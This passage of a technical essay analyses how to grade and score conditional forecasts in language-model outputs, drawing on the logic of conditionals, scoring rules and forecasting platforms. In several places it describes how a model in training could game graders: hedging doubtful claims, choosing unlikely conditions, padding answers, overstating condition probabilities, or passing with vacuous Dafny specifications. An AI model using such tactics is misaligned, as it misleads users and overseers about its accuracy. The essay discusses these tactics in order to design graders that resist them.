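The ranking score is the main evidence for separate stages, since the combined reward has the better Brier score and almost the same share of true claims. Both Brier scores are also worse than the 0.132 that comes from stating 84.4% for every claim when 84.4% of claims are true. Stating the same probability every time would give no calibration error, but it wouldn't help a reader find the false claims. Liu and Wang give more weight to the ranking score for that reason.

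On biographies, CURE raised the share of true claims from 45.7% to 65.9%, but its ranking score was slightly lower than the untrained model's (0.676 against 0.691) and its calibration error was higher (0.189 against 0.124). The probabilities are still useful after training because a developer can drop every claim below a chosen confidence before the model writes its final answer. A higher cutoff makes the answer more accurate but leaves out more facts. The developer can change the cutoff without retraining the model.

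## What a conditional claim says

A grader can score a stated probability once it knows whether the claim is true. But if the city council rejects the repair budget, the forecast about the Varnholt Bridge could be true, false or neither, depending on what "if" means. Philosophers have disagreed about that since antiquity.

### Four accounts of "if"

On all the main accounts, the forecast fails if the council approves the budget (H) and the bridge stays shut (not E). The accounts differ on what to conclude if the council rejects the budget.

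| Council approves (H) | Bridge reopens on time (E) | Material | Three-valued | Possible worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True | True |
| Yes | No | False | False | False |
| No | Yes | True | Void | True or false |
| No | No | True | Void | True or false |

The view of the philosophers Ernest Adams and Dorothy Edgington has no column because they doubt that a conditional states a fact. On their view, it expresses the conditional probability P(E|H).

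On the material reading, "if H, then E" means "not H, or E". This is the standard reading in mathematical logic, and *The Logic of Conditionals*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces it to Philo of Megara in ancient Greece. Edgington sets out the best argument for it in the same encyclopedia's *Indicative Conditionals*. Suppose a bag holds two balls, and all you know is that at least one is red. You can conclude that if the first ball isn't red, the second one is. In general, ruling out "H without E" seems enough to establish "if H, then E". That inference works only if the conditional is true in every remaining case, including those where H is false.

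The main objection is that an unlikely condition makes any conditional probable. Under the material reading,

P(if H, then E) = 1 − P(H) × (1 − P(E|H))

If the council had only a 10% chance of approving the budget, the bridge forecast would have a probability of 0.98. The opposite forecast, that the bridge will stay shut if the council approves, would have a probability of 0.92. The philosopher Paul Grice replied that such conditionals are true but misleading to say, as when someone who knows John is in the pub says he is in the pub or the library. Edgington answers that the problem also affects what people believe. Someone can consistently expect the Republicans to lose an election and reject "if they win, they will double income tax".

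In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti compared a conditional to a bet. Suppose someone bets that a card will be a king if it is a club. If the card is a heart, the bet is void. This fits the way people check forecasts. *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2024) uses the example "if it rains, the match will be cancelled". The claim seems true if it rains and the organisers cancel the match, and false if the match goes ahead in the rain. The three-valued reading also gives the right probability, if "probability" means the chance that the claim is true given that it isn't void. For the bridge, this is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.12), or 0.8.

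The third value, void, causes a problem when conditionals are joined with "and". Take the claim that John will go to the beach if tomorrow is sunny and to the museum if it is wet. If "and" requires both parts to be true, the claim can't be true when only one condition holds. Égré and colleagues therefore ignore void parts, so the whole is true if at least one part is true and none is false. Schwarz, in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, objects that joining a conditional forecast to a certainty, such as "a bridge is a bridge", then makes the whole true whenever the condition fails. That brings back the material reading and raises the probability of the bridge forecast from 0.8 to 0.88.

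Adams and Edgington build on a suggestion by Frank Ramsey, who described judging a conditional as supposing H and then asking how likely E is. Their best argument combines two judgements:

- Someone who has ruled out "H without E", but not H, should be certain of "if H, then E", as with the red balls.
- Someone who thinks H unlikely can still think "if H, then E" unlikely. You might be 90% sure that Sue won't get a job offer, and think there is only a 10% chance that she would decline one.

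No statement with a truth value fits both judgements. If it is true whenever H is false, it can't be improbable when H is improbable. For Sue, the material reading gives 91%. If it can be false when H is false, ruling out "H without E" doesn't make it certain. P(E|H) fits both judgements. The main objection is that a conditional without a truth value is hard to use inside a longer sentence, such as "If the glass broke if it was dropped, it was fragile." Supporters try to paraphrase these sentences, and Edgington notes that every rival account also has difficulty with some of them.

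In 1968, Robert Stalnaker proposed that "if H, then E" is true if E is true in the possible world where H holds and everything else differs as little as possible from the actual world. This explains why "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock" can be true or false even if nobody touches the wire, since its truth depends on whether the wire is live. Stalnaker's definition also lets conditionals combine with "and", "or" and "not" like other statements.

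On this account, the probability of the bridge forecast is 0.48 + 0.4r, where r is the chance, given that the council rejects the budget, that the bridge would have reopened with the money. If r is 0.8, the forecast's probability is 0.8, the same as P(E|H). But if the council would reject the budget mainly because engineers had found hidden damage, r might be only 0.3, and the forecast's probability would be 0.6.

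Edgington gives a case where the possible-worlds account assigns a conditional far too high a probability. Ann will drive along a 100-mile road until she runs out of fuel, and she is equally likely to stop in each mile. If she stops before halfway, the chance that she stops in the 50th mile should be 1 in 50, or 2%. But if she gets past halfway, the most similar world in which she doesn't is presumably one where she stops in the 50th mile. The conditional "if she stops before halfway, she will stop in the 50th mile" is then true whenever she gets past halfway, as well as when she stops in the 50th mile, so the account gives it a probability of 51%.

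### Lewis's triviality argument

Most probabilities are probabilities that some statement is true. It would be convenient if P(E|H) were simply the probability that "if H, then E" is true. In 1976, the philosopher David Lewis proved that this is impossible under four assumptions:

1. "If H, then E" is true or false, and it makes the same statement whatever the speaker believes.
2. For every reasonable set of beliefs, the probability of "if H, then E" equals P(E|H).
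3. Someone who learns a fact X should replace each probability P(Y) with P(Y|X), and the new beliefs are also reasonable.
4. H may turn out to be true with E or without it.

The ordinary rules of probability give

P(if H, then E) = P(if H, then E | E) × P(E) + P(if H, then E | not E) × P(not E)

By assumption 3, P(if H, then E | E) is the probability that someone who had just learned E would give the conditional. By assumption 2, this equals the probability that person would give E, supposing H is true. That probability must be 1, because the person already knows E. In the same way, P(if H, then E | not E) is 0. The equation therefore reduces to P(if H, then E) = P(E), and applying assumption 2 again gives P(E|H) = P(E).

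For the bridge, this would mean that 0.8 equals 0.48. Boylan and Mandelkern's *Triviality and Tenability* gives the example "If the car crashes, the airbag will go off." That conditional is very probable, though the airbag will probably never go off.

By this argument, no fixed statement has a probability that equals P(E|H) for everyone. A grader therefore can't rewrite a conditional forecast as an ordinary claim that is true or false in every outcome and expect the claim's probability always to match P(E|H). P(E|H) may still be the right measure of confidence, and a grader may still be able to check it when the condition holds.

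Lewis (1986) answered two objections to the argument in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*. The argument still works if E is one of several specific, mutually exclusive things a person might learn, even if "not E" is too vague to be all that anyone learns. It also works if evidence only makes E more probable, so it applies to a careful person who never becomes completely certain of the evidence.

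Adams and Edgington avoid the proof's conclusion by rejecting assumption 1, since they don't treat a conditional as a statement of fact. Stalnaker does treat it as one but lets its content depend on the speaker's information, and Lewis accepted that the proof did not affect this reply. But on this view, two people with different evidence could discuss the bridge forecast in the same words and be talking about different statements.

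Supporters of the three-valued reading give up one of the ordinary rules of probability. In *Trivalent Conditionals* (2023), Égré, Rossi and Sprenger prove that P(if H, then E) = P(E|H) without Lewis's result following. In the bridge example, Lewis's equation weights the two cases by P(E) and P(not E), which are 0.48 and 0.52. But if void cases don't count, the weights should come only from cases where the council approves the budget. They are then 0.8 and 0.2, and the total is 0.8, which equals P(E|H).

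Fitelson (2019) objects in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals* that the proof relies on too strong an idea of what rationality requires. Lewis himself kept the material reading for truth and used P(E|H) to determine when a conditional is appropriate to assert. That wouldn't help a grader, which would still have to mark every forecast whose condition failed as true.

### Two conditionals joined by "and"

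An answer may contain several forecasts with different conditions. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2013), in *Conditional random quantities and compounds of conditionals*, combine such forecasts in a way that avoids the problems of the three-valued "and". They give a single conditional, "if H, then E", the value 1 if H and E both happen, 0 if H happens without E, and the conditional's own probability if H doesn't happen. The bridge forecast is worth 0.8 if the council rejects the budget, so its expected value is 0.48 × 1 + 0.12 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.8, which is again 0.8.

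Now add a second forecast: "If the port authority grants a permit, the riverside path will reopen next year." Suppose the permit has a 50% chance, the path has a 90% chance of reopening if the authority grants it, and the two forecasts are independent. *Compound conditionals as random quantities and Boolean algebras* (2022) gives the full rule for such a pair, which assigns these values:

| Outcome | Probability | Value of the pair |
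|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold and both forecasts come true | 0.216 | 1 |
| At least one condition holds and its forecast fails | 0.164 | 0 |
| Only the permit comes through, and the path reopens | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| Only the budget passes, and the bridge reopens | 0.24 | 0.9 |
| Neither condition holds | 0.2 | z |

If one condition fails and the other forecast comes true, the pair is worth the probability of the untested forecast. If both conditions fail, the pair is worth its own expected value, z. Solving z = 0.216 + 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 0.9 + 0.2z gives z = 0.72, or 0.8 × 0.9.

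The result stays within the usual limits for "and". If two claims have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the probability that both are true must be between 0.7 and 0.8. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) notes that these limits don't carry over to three-valued logic. If "and" requires both parts to be true, the pair of forecasts has a probability of 0.57, which is too low. Ignoring void parts gives 0.80, which is acceptable here, but this rule can give values that are far too high. If the permit had a 10% chance and the path then had a 10% chance of reopening, it would give the pair 0.69, though one part has a probability of only 0.1.

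*Algebraic aspects and coherence conditions for conjoined and disjoined conditionals* (2019) adds that the method avoids Lewis's result. Égré and colleagues object that the method works backwards, because a claim's probability should depend on when the claim is true, but here the claim's value depends on its probability. In grading, this means two models that make the same pair of forecasts with different confidence could get different values from the same outcome.

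### How people judge conditionals and bet on them

Psychologists have tested whether people's confidence in a conditional follows P(E|H). Égré and colleagues describe the evidence as complex, but find good support for this when the condition is relevant to the consequent. In 2016, Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues collected online ratings of 144 conditionals set in 12 everyday situations. In one situation, Nicole has sensitive skin and wants a tan. The condition supported the consequent in "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned." In other versions, the condition counted against the consequent or had nothing to do with it, as in "If Nicole knows what a computer is, then she will get sunburned."

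On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, the average rating was 0.19 when the condition supported the consequent, −0.26 when it counted against the consequent, and −0.25 when it was irrelevant. Ratings rose with P(E|H), fastest for supporting conditions. Some items had only three raters. The outcomes of the conditionals were also still open, so the ratings don't show how people would judge a forecast after its condition had failed.

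Boylan and Mandelkern illustrate that question with an imagined bet. Ginger draws one of 100 coins: 60 with two heads, 20 fair, and 20 with two tails. She looks at the coin and decides whether to flip it. She always flips a fair or two-tailed coin, but flips a two-headed one only a third of the time. You bet that if she flips the coin, it will land heads.

If the bet is off whenever she doesn't flip, you should pay up to 50 cents for a chance to win a dollar, because on average 30 of the 60 flips land heads. But if she draws a two-headed coin and puts it away, you could insist that you have won, since it would certainly have landed heads. If bets settle that way, the fair price is 70 cents. Boylan and Mandelkern consider both ways reasonable, though they rely on their own intuition rather than a survey. The prices differ because Ginger's decision to flip depends on the coin, just as a council's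 decision may depend on the state of a bridge.

### How language models judge conditionals

In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (October 2025), Orth, Mondorf and Plank gave the same 144 conditionals to two sizes each of the language models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. For each conditional, the models estimated the probability of the whole statement, its acceptability, and P(E|H), each from 0 to 100.

All four models gave higher ratings when P(E|H) was higher, but relevance affected their ratings differently. With a plain prompt, the largest Llama model's ratings rose by about 0.65 points for each extra point of P(E|H), with no significant difference between relevant and irrelevant conditions. The largest Qwen model's ratings rose much faster when the condition was relevant. Its average for supporting conditions was 0.16, close to the human average of 0.19, while the largest Llama model's was 0.04.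 When the prompt included examples, every model rated a conditional's probability higher than its acceptability. Human ratings didn't show this difference.

If a grader asks a model how good a conditional is, the model's answer may therefore mix probability and relevance, in proportions that depend on the model and the prompt. For a forecast, the grader needs only the probability. Relevance matters more in an explanation, where "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" would be a poor answer even if the TV nearly always works.

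Ozeki, Ando and colleagues tested the material reading more directly in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026). The language model Gemini 3 Flash generated short inferences of ten types from a few examples, and people trained in logic selected 200 of them. The researchers then asked seven models, including four reasoning models trained to work through a problem before answering, whether each conclusion followed. One example starts from the fact that 2 + 2 isn't 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is outside. This is valid under the material reading, but the researchers labelled it unacceptable in everyday reasoning. The table shows how often the models agreed with the everyday label for three of the ten types.

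| Inference | Everyday label | Reasoning models | Other models, reasoning step by step | Other models, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, and if A then B; so B | Follows | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Not A; so if A then B | Doesn't follow | 1.3% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| A; so A and B | Doesn't follow | 100% | 88.3% | 56.7% |

One model had to decide whether "if the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece" follows from the fact that the tower isn't in London. In its written reasoning, it rewrote the conditional as "not P, or Q", noted that "not P" was true, and answered yes.

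Across the six types of inference where formal logic and everyday reasoning disagree, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the formal answer 84% of the time and the everyday answer 9% of the time. Prompting it to use everyday intuition only partly changed this, producing 48% formal answers and 49% everyday ones. Prompting it to use strict logic produced 97% formal answers. The researchers chose the everyday labels themselves and have not yet checked them against the judgements of large numbers of people.

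This experiment didn't involve grading forecasts, but its result suggests that a reasoning model might mark the bridge forecast correct merely because the council rejected the budget. It would then also have to mark "if the council approves the budget, the bridge will collapse" correct. Gaddam and colleagues deliberately built this reading into their fact-checking system, but a reasoning model may apply it without being told to. It is safer to ask the model two factual questions, whether the council approved the budget and, if so, whether the bridge reopened on time. An ordinary program can then apply the rule for void claims, so the model never has to interpret "if".

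### Four uses of "if" in an answer

That design suits forecasts, but many sentences with "if" aren't forecasts, and a failed condition doesn't make them void. (The population figures are invented.)

| Use | Example | What the grader should check | If the condition is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off forecast | If the council approves the budget, the bridge will reopen by the end of next year. | Whether the council approved, then whether the bridge reopened | Void |
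| General rule | If you have kidney disease, avoid this drug. | Medical evidence about people with kidney disease | Check the rule anyway |
| Split by interpretation | If you mean the city, 40,000 people live there; if you mean the district, 90,000. | Both figures | Check both figures anyway |
| Hedge | If I recall correctly, the bridge opened in 1931. | The opening year | Count a wrong year as an error |

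A general rule covers many cases, so the grader can score it without waiting for an event or knowing whether this user has kidney disease. If the grader treated the rule as void for every user with healthy kidneys, a model could tell those users "if you have kidney disease, this drug is safe" without penalty, even if the advice would harm someone who has the disease.

*The Logic of Conditionals* describes a family of logics that read "if A, then C" as "if A, then normally C". Under this reading, a single exception doesn't refute the rule, and an extra condition can reverse the conclusion. A match will normally light if you strike it, but not if you dip it in water first. Likewise, "avoid this drug if you have kidney disease" may be good advice in general but bad for a patient with no other treatment. The grader should therefore check whether the rule normally holds for the group it names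 and, separately, whether the answer omits an exception that matters to the user.

Conditional advice also can't be translated into "not H, or E". Edgington imagines a doctor who tells a nurse, "If the patient is still alive in the morning, change the dressing." Under the material reading, the nurse could carry out the order by killing the patient.

When an answer covers several interpretations of a question, "if" marks which one each part addresses. It works like J. L. Austin's "there are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", cited by Egré and Rott (2021) in *Notes to The Logic of Conditionals*, where the biscuits are there whether or not anyone wants them. The grader can rewrite the population example as "40,000 people live in the city" and "90,000 people live in the district", and check both. If it treated the unintended reading as void, it would miss a false figure there. For relevance,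 though, only the intended reading should count as answering the question. Otherwise, a model could gain marks by adding interpretations nobody would have in mind.

Hedges are the easiest conditionals to misgrade. If a model writes "if I recall correctly, the bridge opened in 1931" and the bridge opened in 1932, the condition is false because the model did not recall correctly. A grader that applied the rule for forecasts would call the claim void, and one that used the material reading would call it true. Neither could ever mark it wrong, because the year must be right whenever the model's recall is. Asking for P(E|H) doesn't help, since that probability is 1 for any year the model names. A model in training could then avoid being marked wrong on any doubtful claim by putting "if I recall correctly" in front of it. The grader should instead treat the sentence as a claim about the opening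 year, made with less than full confidence.

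## Grading a conditional claim when its condition fails

Suppose the answer about the Varnholt Bridge includes another forecast: "If the council sells the bridge this year, the buyer will abolish the toll." The model assigns a 5% probability to a sale (H) and, if there is a sale, a 10% probability to the buyer abolishing the toll (E). By these estimates, the forecast will probably be wrong if the sale goes ahead.

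The council will probably keep the bridge. The table compares three rules for grading the forecast: material, void, and conjunction. The conjunction rule treats the forecast as a prediction that both events will happen.

| Outcome | Probability | Material rule | Conjunction rule | Void rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale, toll abolished | 0.005 | True | True | True |
| Sale, toll kept | 0.045 | False | False | False |
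| No sale | 0.95 | True | False | Void |

This poor forecast counts as true 95.5% of the time under the material rule and 0.5% of the time under the conjunction rule. Under the void rule, it gets a grade 5% of the time and counts as true in 10% of those cases.

The opposite forecast, that a buyer will keep the toll, is a good one. The material rule marks it true 99.5% of the time, so a model that earns a point for each true claim would average 1.95 points for making both forecasts. The conjunction rule marks the good forecast true only 4.5% of the time, far less often than the model's guess about the length of the span. Only the void rule clearly shows which forecast is better, because when it grades them, it marks the good one right 90% of the time and the other 10%.

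### Conditions that can never hold

The material rule causes a known problem in software verification. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a specification requires the output to meet a postcondition if the input meets a precondition. If the precondition is "false", any program passes verification, because no input meets it.

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write such specifications. Their reward gives 0.05 for readable code, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if it passes verification, and up to 0.50 for ruling out wrong outputs. With these rewards alone, an empty specification would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. The researchers therefore give empty specifications a reward of 0, warning that the model might otherwise learn to prefer them. They didn't train a model without this safeguard,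 so the size of the problem is unknown.

A precondition can also be too narrow even when some inputs meet it. One of their examples is a program that finds the largest number in a list, or returns −1 if the list is empty. A specification that covers only non-empty lists doesn't set the output for an empty one. To catch this, the tests include an empty list with a wrong output of 99, and the specification loses credit for failing to reject it. This works because a computer can run the program on any input, but we can't rerun the year to see what would have happened if the council had sold the bridge.

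Mathematical proofs have the same weakness, since anything follows from assumptions that contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. It passed a faithfulness check that translated it back into ordinary mathematics, but a review of the proof showed that two of its assumptions were incompatible. The researchers now replace a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and see whether the proof still works. If it does, the most likely cause is a contradiction in the assumptions.

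### A penalty that applies only when the condition holds

The void rule also works with stated probabilities. Let p be the model's real P(E|H), q the probability it states, and a the outcome, which is 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. The grader charges the Brier penalty (q − a)² if H holds and nothing if it fails. The expected penalty is therefore P(H) times that of the ordinary Brier score:

P(H) × (q − p)² + P(H) × p(1 − p)

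As before, the model does best by stating q = p, so the rule is strictly proper for P(E|H) as long as H has some chance of holding. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* extends this to any proper scoring rule, which the grader applies only when H holds. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2013), in *Quasi Conjunction, Quasi Disjunction, T-norms and T-conorms*, describe the equivalent bet, which is called off if H fails.

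If the real probability is p, an answer of q raises the model's expected penalty by P(H) × (q − p)². The table shows this increase for an answer of 50% when the real probability is 10%.

| Probability of the condition | Cost of stating 50% instead of 10% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.096 |
| 5% | 0.008 |
| 0.1% | 0.00016 |

Honest reporting is still the best strategy in every row, but the incentive for it weakens as the condition becomes less likely. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization, if every answer in a group contains the toll forecast and the council keeps the bridge, the forecast adds nothing to any answer's score, whatever probability the answer states. Only one such prompt in twenty would provide a training signal about the forecast.

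A developer could restore the average incentive by dividing the penalty by P(H), which here means multiplying it by 20, but the results would be much noisier. An honest model that stated 10% would receive a penalty of 16.2 if a buyer did abolish the toll. P(H) would also have to come from a source other than the model, because the model could shrink its own penalties by overstating it.

Another tempting shortcut is to record a number v as the outcome when the condition fails and apply the Brier score as usual. The best report is then

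P(H) × p + (1 − P(H)) × v

Setting v to 1 gives the material rule and a best report of 95.5% on the toll. Setting it to 0 gives the conjunction rule and a best report of 0.5%. Setting it to 0.5, as a grader might do to be neutral, gives 48%. None of these is the 10% the user needs. The score for a void claim must not depend on the stated probability.

### Choosing a score for void claims

Any fixed score for void claims preserves the incentive to state an honest probability, but it can change which claims the model makes. In the table, a void claim always scores zero. When the condition holds, one column subtracts the Brier penalty and the other awards 1 minus that penalty. The figures are expected scores for honest reports.

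| Claim | Stated probability | Penalty (lower is better) | Positive score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a suspension bridge | 95% | 0.048 | 0.953 |
| The bridge will reopen by the end of next year | 48% | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| If the council approves the budget, the bridge will reopen by then | 80% | 0.096 | 0.504 |
| If the council sells the bridge, the buyer will abolish the toll | 10% | 0.005 | 0.046 |

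If a claim scores zero when its condition fails and all other scores are penalties, zero is the best possible score, and a model can usually avoid a penalty by choosing an unlikely condition. The toll forecast scores about ten times better than a well-known fact about the bridge. A forecast of what will happen if the bridge turns out to be made of glass would have an expected penalty of almost zero, whatever it predicted.

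If a void claim scores zero and all other scores are positive, zero is the worst possible score, so the scoring rewards a model for avoiding conditionals. The model would score higher by replacing the forecast about the budget with the plain forecast that the bridge will reopen, but this tells the user less. Adding 1 to every score, which normally makes no difference when the number of claims is fixed, matters here because void claims don't receive the extra point.

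One compromise is to give void claims a fixed penalty. If that penalty is 0.25, the same as for stating 50% on an ordinary claim, the expected penalties are 0.196 for the budget forecast and 0.242 for the toll forecast. A model can then no longer avoid a penalty by choosing an unlikely condition. But the fixed penalty also discourages useful warnings about rare events. If a flood has a 5% chance of happening and the model states with 95% confidence which road it would close, the expected penalty is 0.24, about the same as for stating 50% on a coin toss.

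The rule is no longer proper if each void claim gets the penalty expected under its own forecast, q(1 − q), because that penalty depends on q, even though this may seem fairer. For the toll forecast, an honest report of 10% would have an expected penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.005 for a report of 0%.

A grader can score a conditional claim by how much it improves on a baseline forecast b. If the condition H holds, the claim scores (b − a)² − (q − a)², where q is the reported probability and a is the outcome, 1 or 0. If H fails, the claim scores zero. A model that honestly reports p, its probability given H, expects to score P(H) × (p − b)², which is never negative. A claim whose condition fails scores the same as one that repeats the baseline, so choosing an unlikely condition offers no advantage. The grader still needs a sensible baseline for every claim, and a model that can add as many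 claims as it likes has an incentive to pad its answer.

These incentives are derived from the scoring formulas and remain untested, because no published training experiment appears to have varied the rule for void claims. Turtel and colleagues compared five proper scoring rules, but only on events that had resolved. Huang and colleagues came closest with a reward that penalizes empty specifications, but they did not compare ways to score them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses conditionals labelled true, false or neither to train probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It does not train the model that writes the answers.

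### Leaving void claims out of the average

Many graders average the scores of the claims in an answer. Leaving void claims out of the average is different from giving them zero, because leaving them out reduces the denominator.

Suppose an answer has T unconditional claims with an average probability m of being true. If the condition holds independently of those claims, adding a conditional forecast changes the expected precision by

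P(H) × (p − m)/(T + 1)

Like an ordinary claim, the forecast raises the score only if p is greater than m, but its effect is smaller because the condition may fail. An answer that gives the bridge's type, opening year and designer has an expected precision of 0.85. Adding an ordinary claim with a 10% chance of being true would lower this to 0.66. Adding the toll forecast lowers it only to 0.84, so a model loses very little by including it. If an answer contains only conditional forecasts and every condition fails, the average is 0/0, as it is for an empty answer.

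An all-or-nothing reward doesn't average scores across claims, so a void claim can't be excluded from the average and instead passes as a true one does. The toll forecast therefore passes 95.5% of the time, the same as under the material rule.

Averaging can also distort the stated probabilities when one forecast depends on another. Suppose the model makes these two:

- If the council approves the budget, the bridge will reopen by the end of next year.
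- If the bridge reopens by the end of next year, trams will use it.

In this example, the bridge can't reopen without the budget. If the council approves the budget and the bridge reopens, the grader averages two penalties, so the budget forecast has half the weight. If the council approves the budget but the bridge stays shut, only the budget forecast counts, at full weight. The model therefore loses more by being too optimistic than too pessimistic. If it believes the bridge has an 80% chance of reopening, its best report is about 67%. Adding the penalties instead of averaging them removes this distortion.

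### Scoring the condition as well

A grader can ask for the probability of the condition too. Let h be the model's stated probability of a sale and q its stated probability that a buyer would abolish the toll. The grader applies the logarithmic penalty to h in every case and to q only if the sale happens. The total penalty is

- −ln h − ln q = −ln(hq) if the council sells the bridge and the buyer abolishes the toll
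- −ln h − ln(1 − q) = −ln(h(1 − q)) if the council sells the bridge and the buyer keeps the toll
- −ln(1 − h) if there is no sale

The three probabilities inside the logarithms, hq, h(1 − q) and 1 − h, add up to 1. The two penalties together are therefore a single logarithmic score over all three outcomes, and the model does best by reporting both h and q honestly. Every outcome now affects the score, including the one where the council keeps the bridge.

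The Brier score doesn't add up in this way. A grader could score h and, if the sale happens, q separately, and the rule would still be proper. But if the grader applied the Brier score to the three combined probabilities, stating 50% instead of 10% for the toll would raise the expected penalty by only 0.0008, a tenth of the increase under the void rule. That increase would shrink with the square of P(H).

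Scoring the condition leaves two problems unsolved. The incentive to report q honestly still shrinks in proportion to P(H), even with logarithmic scoring. The model can also still choose a condition that is almost certain to fail. If the condition has a 0.1% probability, the model's expected logarithmic penalty is less than 0.01, compared with 0.21 for the toll forecast. The user does get a stated probability for the condition, which a grader can use to discount far-fetched scenarios.

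### Choosing the questions in advance

If the grader chooses both the condition and the consequent, the model can't avoid being scored by picking an unlikely condition. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, does this with conditional pairs, which it launched in February 2023. Each pair links two existing yes-or-no questions, a "parent" that supplies the condition and a "child" that supplies the outcome. Forecasters give one probability for the child assuming the parent resolves yes and another assuming it resolves no.

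In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the parent question, or condition, was whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would reach a 5% market share by March 2024. The child question was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community forecast for the child question was 56% if Bing reached that share and 44% if it didn't. If Bing fell short and Alphabet fell below $1 trillion anyway, Metaculus would score the 44% like any other forecast of an event that happened, and ignore the 56%.

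Once both questions resolve, exactly one of the two branches counts, so a forecaster always receives a score. Forecasters still have little incentive to be careful on the branch whose condition is unlikely. If Bing had a 5% chance of reaching the target, a careless forecast for that branch would go unscored 95% of the time. The parent is a separate question, so forecasters can also predict whether the condition will hold.

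Metaculus distinguishes two reasons for not scoring a question. It annuls a question if the facts are clear but an assumption failed, such as when a condition doesn't hold. It resolves a question as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened. AI graders need the same distinction, because better evidence might settle an ambiguous claim but can't settle one whose condition failed.

Metaculus ran a tournament of conditional pairs, the Conditional Cup, from October 2023 to December 2024. It has also extended the format to numeric and date outcomes, with a full probability distribution for each branch.

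AI forecasting services also forecast both branches of a conditional. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for a commercial tool, explains that the tool's AI forecasts the outcome with and without the condition in a single process to keep the two branches coherent. If the forecasts are nearly identical, the condition probably has little bearing on the outcome.

One of its examples is a forecast of when the US government will lift a restriction on an AI model, assuming a genuine risk of foreign access caused the restriction. The forecast may help a reader think through the possibilities, but it could be hard to score because the government's real reason might never become public. Both the condition and the outcome need clear resolution criteria.

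For training, a developer can also collect past events and keep only the questions whose condition H held, so that every question produces a score. This doesn't bias the estimate of P(E|H), which already assumes that H is true, but selecting questions partly by whether the outcome E happened would. The model must not already know the outcomes. Rare conditions will still leave few questions, since only about 50 out of 1,000 conditions with a 5% chance each will have held. Results on fixed questions are also weak evidence of how a model will behave when it writes a free-form answer and chooses its own conditions.

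### Grading the link

A grader can check the evidence that connects the condition to the outcome without waiting for the condition to be met. For the toll forecast, the grader might look at what happened after other cities sold toll bridges. If 3 of 30 buyers abolished the toll, that supports a probability of about 10%, whether or not this council ever sells its bridge.

Another model could make the estimate. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025) trains models to estimate the probability of a statement in a given context, using human judgements and probabilities generated by other language models. The researchers acknowledge that the generated probabilities can be inaccurate and biased. A grader that relied on the estimates would carry those errors into its grades. If the estimator put the toll forecast at 30%, the model being graded would score best by stating 30%, even if it had good reason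 to believe 10%.

Grading against the real outcome when the condition holds and against the estimate when it fails would barely help. The council keeps the bridge 95% of the time, so a forecaster would still score best by reporting 29%. The estimate is more useful for finding forecasts that need a closer look, or as a small part of the reward.

The grader must also decide whether it is checking a probability or a connection. Mark's TV may be likely to work when he is wearing socks, even though the socks have no effect on it. To measure the probability alone, Orth and colleagues asked models to suppose that Mark is wearing socks and then judge how likely it is that his TV will be working. A grader could ask the same question without the supposition and compare the answers. If they match, the condition adds nothing, and the claim would be clearer without it.

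### Checking forecasts against each other

Some errors show up before any event resolves. A model's probabilities should satisfy

P(H) × P(E|H) = P(H and E)

If the model gives a 5% chance of a sale and a 10% chance that the toll ends given a sale, it should give a 0.5% chance of both happening. If it instead gives 2% for both happening, that implies a 40% chance that the toll ends given a sale, so at least one of its three answers must be wrong.

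In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this rule and nine others on eight language models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities, with conditional bets cancelled if the condition failed. They counted a violation if this profit reached 0.01, roughly what a trader could make from a model that gave 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

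This measure is also less sensitive when the condition is unlikely. For the toll forecast, the gap between 10% and 40% gives a guaranteed profit of about 0.005, so the model would pass. If the sale had a 60% chance, the same gap would give about 0.07, seven times the threshold.

More consistent models were usually more accurate. On questions from forecasting platforms, the size of a model's violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with its Brier score, or 0.87 using a second measure of inconsistency. On questions that a language model had written from news articles, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.69. Error rates on a general knowledge test were less closely correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets. The researchers caution that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting.

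Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that gave 5% to the sale, 90% to the toll ending if the sale happened, and 4.5% to both would satisfy the rule even if 90% was far too high. A model that answered 0% to everything would also satisfy it.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by adjusting its answers to related questions to make them more consistent. They used rules about opposites, paraphrases and expected evidence, but not the conditional rule. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used, but didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

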